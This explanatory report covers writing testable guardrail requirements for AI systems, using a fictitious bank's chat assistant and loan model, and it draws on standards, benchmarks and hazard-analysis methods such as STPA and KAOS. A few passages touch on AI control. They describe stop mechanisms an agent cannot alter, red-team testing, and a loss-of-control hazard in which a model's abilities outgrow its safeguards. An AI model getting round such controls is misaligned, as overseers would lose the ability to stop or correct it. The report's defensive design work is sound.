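# Setting guardrail requirements at the design stage of AI projects: refusals, safety breaks and explainability

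## What a guardrail requirement is

A guardrail requirement is a written, testable limit that an AI system must keep to, agreed at the design stage. It may specify what the system must refuse, when it must stop, or what it must be able to explain. The project team writes these requirements alongside those for speed, cost and function, and tests the finished system against them before release. Much of the practical guidance comes from banking, where AI systems answer customers' questions and score loan applications.

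Shah and Person's *Using AI Guardrails to Mitigate Risk and Safeguard Innovation* briefly advises teams to define requirements at the outset and gives two examples: "This chatbot must have safety breaks to handle disallowed questions" and "This credit scoring model must be explainable to comply with Basel model risk guidelines". (Basel here means the international committee that sets standards for bank supervision.) Both writers work for Synechron, a consultancy that sells guardrail software, so their page is an example of industry advice and not evidence that the advice works.

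Suppose a bank copies the two sentences into its plans for two systems. One is a customer chat assistant that will handle 1,000,000 conversations a month, 5,000 of them containing a disallowed request. The other is a model that will score 40,000 consumer loan applications a month, of which the bank will decline 12,000. The bank, the systems and the figures are fictitious.

The testers of the chat assistant get stuck at once because they don't know which requests are disallowed. A request for help with forging a payslip presumably is, but a customer who asks how to recognise a forged payslip could be a landlord or a forger. The testers also don't know how often the assistant may fail. One version might fulfil 5 of the 5,000 disallowed requests and another 500, yet both could be said to "have safety breaks". Nobody has been named to judge the results, and the engineer who built the filter may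 read a transcript quite differently from a compliance officer. The term "safety break" also needs a clearer definition. Shah and Person mean a mechanism that pauses or shuts down a system when it detects a risk, which is a drastic response to a single disallowed request. It is more useful to define a safety break more widely, as behaviour that interrupts the system's normal operation when a set condition holds, so that the system refuses, stops or hands over to a person.

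"Explainable" has the same gaps. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which a person can get an explanation of a model's output. The definition doesn't set a minimum extent or specify the person, who could be a statistician at the bank or an applicant who has never heard of a scoring model. The international standards body ISO, in a definition that appears in the Australian Department of Industry's *Terms and definitions*, describes explainability as the system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans understand. Neither definition explicitly requires the explanation to be true. A guardrail requirement must include that condition, so explainability here means the degree to which someone can truthfully state the reasons for a model's output to a given audience.

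The reference to guidelines does not make the sentence an adequate requirement. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, existing rules on model risk deal with explainability only at a very high level. Guidelines also change. In 2026, American bank supervisors replaced guidance that had been in place since 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. If a requirement only refers to such a document, its meaning can change without anyone at the bank editing it.

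Researchers also often leave rules vague or unstated. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of AI agents, which act through software tools. It examined whether someone with the rules and a log of the agent's actions could prove that the agent had followed the rules. 61% of the benchmarks stated no rules, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". Only 9% had rules that someone could check. For example, one rule bars an airline agent from helping with a cancellation once the customer has flown any part of the trip, which anyone with the flight record can check.

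Hong and colleagues also tried to infer a benchmark's rule from its graded answers, and found contradictions. In one customer-records benchmark, the agent was supposed to reject a question about whether a sales lead counted as qualified, on privacy grounds, but answer a nearly identical question elsewhere. No single rule fits both grades. Benchmarks show what researchers attend to, so the 85% does not measure companies' requirements. Still, a bank that starts from sample conversations and postpones the rule could easily end up with the same contradictions.

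### Principle, policy, requirement, guardrail

The word "guardrail" has no settled meaning in AI, so a manager who reports having guardrails could mean a steering committee or a list of banned keywords. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) uses the word for guidelines and processes of every sort, including committees and staff training. The *Annex III glossary of terms* from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, confines it to things that constrain an AI system to ensure or prevent certain outputs. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses it for a check on the text entering or leaving a language model, which can be as simple as a search for banned keywords. The US Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced an official lexicon for finance, on the grounds that inconsistent terms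 were getting in the way of oversight.

A middle course is to define a guardrail as any technical or procedural limit on what an AI system may do, output or decide. This includes software filters and compulsory review by a loan officer, but excludes staff training, which affects the system only indirectly.

Guardrails are the last of four things that people tend to run together. A principle states a value. A policy turns the value into a written account of what the system must not do, or must always do, and a disallowed request is simply one that the system must not fulfil under that policy. The guardrail requirement fixes what the system has to do about it and how reliably. The guardrail is the filter, rule or procedure that does the work. For the bank, the four might look like this (the percentages are only illustrations):

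| | Chat assistant | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Do customers no harm | Be open with applicants |
| Policy | The assistant must not help anyone forge documents or enter another person's account | Every declined applicant must get the true main reasons |
| Guardrail requirement | On a test set fixed in advance, the assistant fulfils at most 1% of disallowed requests and refuses at most 1% of permitted ones | For every declined application the system records the main factors behind the score, and an independent recalculation gives the same factors |
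| Guardrail | A second model that reads each draft answer and can block it | A check that holds back any decline letter without confirmed factors |

A 1% limit would let the assistant fulfil 50 disallowed requests in a typical month. The bank's lawyers may find that far too many, and they can object to the limit because it is stated as a number. The engineers can still replace the second model with something better, since the requirement does not specify how to meet the limit.

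The difference between a policy and a guardrail is clearest in newer products that take the policy as an input. *LPG* (2026) describes guardrails that read a policy in ordinary language and judge each conversation against it, with no retraining when the policy changes. The paper also reports that shuffling the order of the rules changed the accuracy of one such system, DynaGuard, by up to 7.4 percentage points. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 specialised guard models on carrying out written policies and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. So a bank with a careful policy and a product that accepts it does not yet know whether the product will enforce it.

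A project can also have a guardrail without a requirement. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, recorded such a case in *Output guardrails* (2024). Red-team tests, in which people attack a system on purpose, had exposed problems that the team did not expect to fix by improving the model's instructions. The team considered several separate checks, one combined check and a specially trained model. It chose the combined check, a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after each answer, partly to meet the date of a live pilot. Early accuracy tests looked good, but the team left fuller assessment for later, including how often the check blocked harmless answers, and the decision record contains no figure that the check had to reach. The team openly accepted this for a closed pilot, but a bank opening its assistant to every customer would find the same approach harder to defend.

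### Why nobody can specify these systems case by case

Requirements for ordinary software can be more direct. If a program calculates overdraft interest, the bank can write down the formula, and anyone with a calculator can find the right answer for any account. In the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) describes machine learning as a shift from this deductive way of working to an inductive one, in which engineers generalise from examples and then measure whether the result is good enough for its use.

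The bank's two systems are hard to specify for different reasons. The chat assistant is built on a language model, which takes in text, estimates which fragments of text are likely to come next, picks one, adds it and repeats. No list of inputs and correct outputs could cover the assistant, because customers can type anything and the same question can produce different answers on different days, several of which may be good.

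The loan model is much narrower. It takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and returns one number, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. The same facts normally give the same number, and the bank compares it with a cut-off. The bank can't check the estimate when it makes the decision, because it learns only years later whether an applicant repays. For the 12,000 people declined each month, it never learns whether they would have repaid the loan they asked for.

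Explainability requirements also differ between the two systems. The Association of Banks in Singapore leaves explainability out of its handbook on generative AI because it considers this beyond banks' present control. But a lender that builds its own scoring model can choose one with explainability in mind, and credit law gives it a reason to. The new American supervisory guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative ones, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. At a large American bank, the guidance would apply to the loan model but not the chat assistant.

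Some requirements don't have to tolerate failures, because ordinary code outside the model can enforce them. Hong and colleagues examined the checkable rules for three agents (an airline's, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant) and judged that conventional code could enforce 74% of them. The figure is rough, since a language model had generated the medical assistant's rules. The airline's software, for example, can block the cancellation of someone else's ticket, whatever the language model outputs. Code mostly could not enforce rules about tone, invented facts or what counts as an "explicit" request.

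There is a mathematical argument against using the word "never" in limits that depend on meaning. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. A guard is exact if it blocks everything forbidden and passes everything else. For a language model that can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the correct verdict on whether an output is forbidden. An exact guard would itself be such an algorithm. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on every program that would do something harmful when run is undecidable, so any guard for it gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs.

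Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule of the form "never output X", where X is defined by meaning or effect, is better written as a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use and a stated adversary. The recommendation is good, but the theorem supports it less than it first seems to. A real assistant has a maximum answer length, so the set of forbidden answers is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, as Amer and colleagues stress. The unreliability measured in *SafePyramid* is the more pressing reason for the bank to specify an error rate.

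### Stages and people

An AI project passes through design, building, testing, release and operation. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses slightly finer divisions and assigns safety work to each phase. During what this report calls design, the team defines the system's purpose and the harms it might do, then sets safety requirements, risk tolerances and fallback procedures. Engineers build the guardrails along with the rest of the system. Testing includes stress tests and independent validation. Release requires a way to roll the system back, and operation requires monitoring, incident reports and periodic audits.

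The Association of Banks in Singapore assigns system design and data collection mainly to the companies that develop the underlying models, and concentrates on later stages. This is fair for a language model that a bank rents from a supplier. But the bank still designs the assistant around the model, and can set requirements for which topics it covers, which accounts it can reach and when a member of staff takes over. Software may shorten the work of turning a design into controls. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) presents a method that extracts rules from a project's design documents and turns them into instructions for a guard model. The trial was small, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each of two workplace applications.

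Several people at the bank have to agree on the wording. The product owner is responsible for the product's purpose and knows the consequences of wrongly refusing a customer. Engineers know what they can build and measure. The security team understands how attackers think, the lawyers know the legal duties, and the risk department has to decide how much failure the bank will accept. Amer and colleagues insist on separating the policymaker, who must justify what deserves protection, from those who turn the policy into rules and enforce them. Otherwise, an engineer who adjusts a filter's sensitivity ends up deciding what customers may ask.

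Outside experts can also help. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) followed nine mental health specialists through 19 workshops with OpenAI on how its models should answer people in distress. They then built a shared drafting tool that let experts test a policy on a model while writing it, and tried the tool with 22 specialists in mental health and law. Compared with a simpler set-up, groups using the tool produced more ideas missing from the AI companies' published policies, including more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert.

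Those participants were professionals, though, not patients or clients. The bank's equivalents of patients and clients are its customers and loan applicants, including those it turns down. A lawyer can check that a decline letter meets the legal standard, but the bank has to test the letter with applicants to find out whether they can understand it. It can do this with draft letters before it has a model.

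## Why requirements are set before building starts

The bank could instead build both systems, watch how they fail and then write its limits. Security engineers have argued against leaving protections until after the build since the 1970s, and from December 2027 EU law will require the makers of many high-risk AI systems to reduce risks through design where they can. The best-known economic argument for starting early, that an early fix costs far less than a late one, rests on weaker evidence than its popularity suggests.

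### Secure by design

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out principles for designing systems that keep information away from people who shouldn't see or change it. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless someone has given a reason to allow it. They write that listing the cases to refuse instead "presents the wrong psychological base for secure system design" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars*). Denying access by default also makes a designer's omissions easier to notice, because users soon complain when they are refused something legitimate. If a designer forgets to forbid something dangerous, nobody may notice until an attacker does.

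The principle of least privilege gives each program and user only the access the job needs. An assistant that tells customers their balance needs to read only the logged-in customer's accounts, and it doesn't need to be able to move money.

Both principles work better for an assistant's actions than for its conversation. The bank can list the account functions the assistant may use and have ordinary code block all others. Nobody can list every permitted question, so a policy on disallowed requests is mostly a list of things to refuse, an approach Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. The bank therefore has good reason to limit what the assistant can access rather than rely on refusals alone.

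Secure by design now also means that security is the maker's responsibility and is decided when a product is designed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has led the campaign for this approach. According to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, the agency and its partners published their first joint guidance in April 2023 and a fuller version that October. In May 2024 CISA added a pledge for software makers, which 68 companies signed at the start and more than 250 have now signed, by CISA's count. Signatories of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a good-faith effort towards its goals over the following year. The pledge is voluntary and not legally binding, so the number of signatures measures support, and a buyer can learn little from it about any one product.

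In 2023, *Guidelines for secure AI system development* applied the same approach to AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published the guidelines with agencies from 16 other countries. The chapter on design starts with staff training and threat modelling, in which a team works out who might attack the system, how, and what would happen if a component were compromised or behaved unexpectedly. Under the guidelines, the team should also be confident that AI suits the task.

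After that come choices about the system itself. The agencies want teams to:

- decide whether to train a model, adapt an existing one or rent access to one, and to check the security of any supplier
- restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary
- make the most secure settings the default, and have users opt in to riskier capabilities
- tell users which uses are prohibited
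- weigh how well they can explain a model's outputs when choosing it, since a simpler model may be easier to interpret than a large one.

A bank could get a useful list of decisions from this chapter in a few meetings, but it would still have to write its own requirements. The agencies call for "effective guardrails around model outputs" where necessary, but let each team decide what counts as effective.

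ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned much of this advice into a formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It builds on the 2023 guidelines and went through consultation with national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the design provisions, makers and operators *shall* document the business need for a system together with its security risks. They *shall* give it only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. Makers *shall* also manage the risk from unneeded capabilities, such as image processing in a model used for a text-only product.

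The standard recommends human oversight and explainable outputs but does not require them. This is understandable in a security standard, but a bank could therefore meet every mandatory design provision with a loan model whose decisions nobody can explain.

*Baseline Security Controls*, from the American research organisation RAND, is more concrete but narrower. Its list for the design phase covers algorithms, computing equipment, data and staff. For instance, a team should keep the keys to its AI services in a secret manager, separate sensitive networks from the rest, let only authorised people start or change a training run, and vet the companies that supply data. It should also keep access logs for 90 days for computing sites on its own premises. These controls protect the bank's systems from thieves and saboteurs. They don't cover what the assistant should refuse or what the bank should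 tell a declined applicant, so a team that completed the list would still have no guardrail requirements for the system's behaviour.

CIS and SAFECode's *Updated guidance expands AI considerations and strengthens assessment resources* (July 2026) announced a new edition of a guide that helps buyers assess software makers' security practices. The new edition covers AI in more depth.

### Compliant by design

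Under the corresponding principle for law, compliant by design, a team turns its legal duties into product requirements before building starts. The principle grew out of privacy by design, which the Canadian privacy regulator Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s. The EU made a version of privacy by design binding in Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. An organisation must put data protection measures in place both when it decides how to process personal data and during the processing. By default, it may process only the data that each purpose needs. If the bank wants to keep every chat transcript indefinitely in case it proves useful, it has to justify that before any customer uses the chat.

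The EU's AI Act extends this approach from personal data to the wider risks of AI. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the current text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and then address them in a set order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks that can't be eliminated. It must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need, and training where appropriate.

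Suppose the bank finds that applicants' postcodes act as a stand-in for ethnicity in its loan model. It could rebuild the model without them, have loan officers review declines from the affected areas, or warn its staff about the problem. Under Article 9 the bank couldn't settle for the warning if a redesign were feasible. (Dropping the postcode might not be enough, since other facts about an applicant can carry the same information.)

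"Technically feasible" is open to argument, and so is the test for residual risk, meaning the risk left after all controls are in place. The provider must judge that risk to be "acceptable", but Article 9 sets no level, so the bank has to choose the number itself. It must then test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is close to the definition of a guardrail requirement. Strictly, "prior" here means before the test, so a provider could build the whole system, choose its thresholds the week before testing and still comply with that sentence. It would have more trouble showing that it had reduced risks through design, because the design would already be finished.

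The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Credit assessment is in the first group, as the National Law Review notes, and was originally due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026. If the bank lends in the EU, its loan model will probably come under them in December 2027.

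A system in use before the rules apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore release its loan model in November 2027 and stay outside Article 9 as long as it made no significant design changes. Lenders then don't have to rush to rebuild old models, but they have a reason to put off improvements, even though the law is meant to encourage good design.

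In one part of the Omnibus, a legal duty extends to individual guardrails. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for the purpose, and also general image tools where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the regulation's preamble include refusal training, output controls and "runtime prompt guardrails". Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Anyone designing an image generator for the European market now has a legal reason to specify its refusals and to plan how to demonstrate that they work.

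### Choices that are hard to reverse

Early requirements are most useful for choices that become part of the system's structure. Other limits, such as the sensitivity of a filter, the wording of a refusal and the list of banned topics, are settings. A team can change these in an afternoon and then only has to test the system again.

**Model type.** A bank can score loans with a simple points table, in which each fact about the applicant adds or subtracts a fixed amount, or with a model that combines hundreds of small decision rules. The points table shows which facts lowered a score. With the complex model, the bank needs another method to estimate the reasons and must check that the estimates are accurate. If it discovers after release that it can't state its reasons truthfully, it may have to build a different model, set a new cut-off and repeat the validation. For the assistant, the main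 decision is whether to rent a language model or run one in-house. A bank that rents one usually can't inspect it and may have to accept the supplier's updates.

NCSC and CISA observe that training data defines how a system behaves. Engineers can delete a record from a database, but to remove its influence on a trained model they usually have to retrain the model, and they need to know which records to leave out. ETSI warns that teams will probably discover deliberately corrupted data only after training, if at all. It also requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, a record that nobody can reliably reconstruct two years later.

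Revoking the assistant's access to data is technically easy, but by the time the bank does it, product managers may have built features that depend on the data, and copies may remain in chat logs and test sets. If the assistant has already shown one customer another customer's transactions, no later change can undo the disclosure.

**Tool permissions.** Suppose a bank's assistant logs in to the account system as one user with broad access. The account system can't tell which customer a request is for, so it can't block a request for the wrong customer's data. The only protection is the language model's behaviour, which is the least reliable part. To fix this, the bank has to change both systems and pass each customer's identity through every connection between them. The engineers would have chosen a different structure if a requirement had said from the start that "the account system must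 check each request against the logged-in customer's own rights".

Permissions matter even more for agents. A chatbot that misreads a request gives a bad answer, but an agent can send a wrong payment and then take five more steps that assume it was right. Three controls are especially hard to add to an agent later: blocks on actions it must never take, a requirement that a person approve certain actions each time, and a way to stop the agent that it can't alter. The agent's environment must also restrict access to both files and the network, because an agent that can't change system files could still send out confidential data.

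A team cannot settle every permission in advance, because the access an agent needs varies with the task, and tests before release are a poor guide to what it will do over a long series of steps. At the start, the team can build the mechanism for granting and withdrawing permissions, then decide individual permissions task by task. Some of the work falls to whoever runs the agent, because a customer in a hurry can give full control of the computer to an agent that the developer shipped with narrow permissions.

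### Are early fixes cheaper?

Many project managers would give a simpler reason for setting requirements early, which is that mistakes in them cost far more to fix later. NCSC and CISA make a similar claim when they promise that secure design "will prevent costly redesigns later". This is plausible, since changing one sentence in a specification after building starts may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, plus the tests and manuals.

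The best-known evidence for setting requirements early is a curve that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981, using data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. For larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. The curve for small projects was much flatter.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind the claim. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or related work. A NASA report listed nine sources for the effect, but only one used real project data and several were fictitious examples. There were some independent reports of steep rises, including one from the telecoms company Nortel on repairs after release, but the data were no longer available to check.

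They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, with banking among the most common fields. Developers had logged their working time and recorded when each defect entered the product and when someone removed it. To estimate the cost of a fix, the study divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it turned up. For mistakes made in the requirements, the results were:

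| Where the team fixed the mistake | Median time (minutes) | Time within which 90% of fixes fell (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Test of a single unit | 10 | 40 |
| Test of combined units | 33 | 95 |
| Test of the whole system | 24 | 126 |

The times varied so much within each stage that statistical tests couldn't distinguish the stages. Only one comparison in the whole study showed a significant rise. Mistakes from the planning phase took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit tests. Menzies and colleagues concluded that the effect is not a general law and may persist only in some kinds of project.

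This is strong evidence against a hundredfold rise in projects like these, but much weaker evidence against a twofold or threefold rise, because the later figures in the table are higher and we could easily miss a modest increase in such noisy data.

The projects were also unusual in that they all used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning, personal reviews and inspections by colleagues. The method came from the institute where two of the four researchers worked. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. So the study shows that late fixes took fairly little effort for teams that had already worked hard on early ones, but it doesn't cover teams that ignore their requirements until the final test. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. Menzies and colleagues had no data from after delivery, and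 they accept that the effect may persist in architecturally complex systems.

Neither Boehm nor Menzies and colleagues were studying AI, and their numbers are hard to apply to it. An engineer can reword the assistant's instructions in ten minutes, but that change can alter the answer to any question, including ones the assistant used to handle well, so the bank has to repeat its tests on both refusals and permitted requests. Engineers can often show that a repair to ordinary software affects only one part of the program, but they can rarely show this for a trained model. Most of the cost of fixing a model probably comes from finding out what else the fix changed.

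Counting the minutes developers spend on a fix also leaves out the people the system affects. If the bank discovers six months after release that its loan model has been producing false reasons, its engineers might fix the fault in a day, but the bank will still have 72,000 misleading decline letters to correct. Some of the applicants who received them will have paid off the wrong debt or given up on borrowing.

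The bank would do better to leave Boehm's curve out of its business case, because it has firmer reasons for setting requirements early. Some structural choices are expensive to change later, and some harms can't be undone. A pass mark agreed before anyone has seen a result is also much harder to lower when a launch date is approaching and people who have spent a year on the product are tempted to accept whatever error rate it achieved.

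### When early requirements go stale

One objection to setting requirements before building starts is that nobody knows enough yet. Customers will ask the assistant for things nobody predicted in the workshops, attackers will find new tricks, and the supplier may replace the language model before the product is ready. A team that treats its first list of requirements as final could spend months meeting one that no longer matters, while missing a risk that appeared in the second week of testing.

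Early requirements are compatible with iterative development, the usual objection to them, provided that the team expects to revise them. In iterative development, the team builds the product in short rounds, tests each version and revises its plans based on what it finds. The projects that Menzies and colleagues studied generally worked this way, with teams meeting at least weekly to review progress and plan again. Article 9 also describes risk management as a continuous process, with regular updates throughout a system's life, and ETSI requires makers and operators to reconsider threats whenever they introduce a new setting.

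Iteration works less well for structural choices. Menzies and colleagues describe how the US defence department builds something like an aircraft carrier. Engineers design the ship's basic architecture in detail at the start, because bad early decisions there may be too expensive to change, while smaller teams develop the radar displays in rounds within that structure. In an older project, a missile defence system with a million lines of code, changes to the design took about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing, but the effort needed for fixes in those later stages rose only slowly. Boehm attributed this slow rise to the team's early work on risks in the architecture.

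The bank can divide its requirements in a similar way. Before anyone writes code, it should decide which accounts the assistant can reach, how the account system checks a customer's identity, and whether the assistant must be able to give the true reasons for the loan model's decisions. The bank can start with a provisional list of disallowed requests and add to it after each round of tests.

A trial may show that a 1% error limit is unrealistic or far too generous, and the bank should be free to change it. But a team that has just failed a test can present a lower standard as a lesson from the trial. The policymaker, not the engineers whose work failed, should approve any change to a limit, with a written reason, before the next round of testing begins.

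## From a risk assessment to a list of requirements

The limits that the bank's policymaker approves should come from a risk assessment, which is a structured search for the ways one system could do harm, with an estimate of how serious and likely each one is. Engineers can't build from the assessment alone. If it lists "misinformation: high risk", somebody still has to decide what the assistant must do about misinformation and how a tester would check that it does so.

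### Seven steps, with a wrong interest rate as the example

Suppose the chat assistant might tell a customer the wrong interest rate on a loan. The team can turn that risk into a requirement in seven steps.

The risk assessment begins by describing what the system will be used for and the limits of that use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows a tool for this from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf's version for AI covers the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which data and users reach the system, protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. The bank could write that the assistant answers logged-in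 customers' questions about their own accounts and the bank's published products, and that it doesn't move money, recommend investments or discuss anyone else's account.

The team then lists the harms, including harms to people who never use the system. For example, a customer might take out a loan they can't afford, or a landlord might accept a payslip forged with the assistant's help.

For each harm, the team looks for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to it. The customer's unaffordable loan is a harm, and an answer containing the wrong rate is a hazard. Many customers will spot the right rate in the contract, so the hazard often causes no harm. The team still looks for it because the bank controls what its assistant sends but not how carefully people read contracts.

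The next step is to rank the risks. Khlaaf uses a grid with four levels of severity and five of frequency, adapted from MIL-STD-882E, the American military's standard for system safety. A consequential error is "major" if it affects a few people and "critical" if it affects many. A single misquoted rate would therefore be major, while an outdated rate that the assistant quoted for a week would be critical.

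A low probability can still mean many failures when a system handles a lot of traffic. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Disallowed requests turn up in one of every 200 conversations with the assistant, well within that range. A 1% limit allows harmful answers in only one in 20,000 conversations, which looks negligible on the grid but amounts to 50 a month, or more than one a day. The bank should write the monthly count next to the probability. Khlaaf also accepts that nobody has a good way to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail, so a ranking is more useful for deciding what to work on first than for showing that a risk is acceptable.

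The team can now choose a control. For the interest rate, ordinary code could insert the figure from the bank's product database, so the language model never generates it. The requirement is then "every interest rate in an answer must match the product database when the assistant sends the answer".

The last step is to record the residual risk. Khlaaf's template has one column for the risk score before the controls and another for the score after them, and the team repeats the process until no unacceptable risk remains. In this case, the database could be wrong, or the assistant could surround a correct rate with misleading text. A named person should accept the remaining risk. The team should also maintain traceability by keeping a record that links each risk to its requirement, control and test result. If a test fails later, people can use the record to see which harm has become possible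 again.

### The order of controls

Safety engineers choose controls in a fixed order of preference. They remove the hazard if they can, engineer against it if they can't, and rely on procedures and warnings only for the risk that remains. MIL-STD-882E has a more detailed version of this order, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar one for high-risk systems.

The bank's assistant might show one customer another customer's transactions. The bank can remove most of this hazard by having the account system release only the logged-in customer's records. An engineered control would be a filter that scans each answer for account numbers that don't belong to the customer, which would catch some disclosures before they are sent. A procedure would have staff read a sample of transcripts every week and telephone anyone affected, though only after the disclosure had happened.

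The controls at the bottom of the order depend on people doing the right thing each time. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the problems to consider when a person supervises a model. A loan officer who has agreed with the model 300 times in a row is unlikely to check the next application carefully.

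The order is a good default, but it has two weaknesses for AI. First, removing a hazard often removes something useful too. An assistant that never discusses loans can't misquote a rate, but its customers have to telephone instead. Second, the middle category, engineering, is very broad. It includes both a block in ordinary code and a filter built on a second language model, and the filter may well be less reliable than a careful person. When a team settles for a lower control, it should record why the higher one wasn't feasible, since that is the decision an auditor or a court is most likely to question.

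### Finding hazards in the way a system is controlled

Finding the hazards is the hardest step. A group of experienced people will think of the obvious ones, and the methods below give them a systematic way to look for others.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from a theory of accidents. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, sets out five steps:

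1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through the commands and identify how each could become unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

The third step relies on a standard set of four questions. At the bank, one command is to send a letter to a declined applicant, and the analyst would ask what happens in each of these cases:

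- **The command is missing.** The applicant gets no letter and never learns about a mistake in their credit file.
- **The command itself does harm.** The letter gives reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.
- **The timing or order is wrong.** The letter goes out before a loan officer finishes a review that reverses the decision.
- **The command stops too soon or lasts too long.** This applies to continuing actions, such as a hold on an account that the bank lifts before an investigation ends. A letter has no duration, so the analyst moves on.

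Suppose the analyst asks why a letter might give the wrong reasons. One answer is that the bank updated its loan model on Monday, but the letter software still has last week's table of reasons. Both the model and the letter software work as designed, yet thousands of letters give the wrong reasons. A team that tested each part separately would probably miss this. This leads to a requirement that the score and the reasons come from the same version of the model.

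*Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports a similar finding from a different system, a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. Its analysis found calls to the model that the tool never logged, outputs attributed to different versions of the model, and a report that was emailed with unresolved validation errors. These hazards were all in the software around the language model, so a better model would not have removed them.

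STPA requirements can also come in pairs, with the second applying when the first isn't met. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example for the hazard that an AI model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. The first requirement is that the safeguards must match the model's abilities at all times. The second is that if they don't, the system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle. The bank could likewise require the letter software to compare version numbers and hold back every letter if they differ.

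STPA uses a list of losses and a control diagram to produce a list of unsafe commands, their causes and the requirements that prevent them. It takes a lot of skilled labour. It considers worst cases without estimating how likely they are, so the team has to rank the results separately. The analysis covers only what the diagram shows, so if the diagram leaves out the loan officers' power to override the model, the team won't examine it.

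### Finding hazards by trying to defeat a goal

KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues began developing around 1990, starts with the goals a system should achieve. The analyst breaks each goal into smaller ones until a single person or piece of software can be responsible for each. A goal assigned to the new software becomes a requirement, while one assigned to a person or another system is an expectation, which the software's makers rely on but can't enforce.

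The search for hazards comes from obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier set out in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000). Let G be a goal and D the known facts about the setting. A condition O is an obstacle to G if two things are true:

- D and O together imply that G fails.
- O is consistent with D, so it could actually happen.

A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete if G must hold whenever D holds and none of the obstacles occurs. To find obstacles, the analyst negates the goal and asks what could make the negation true.

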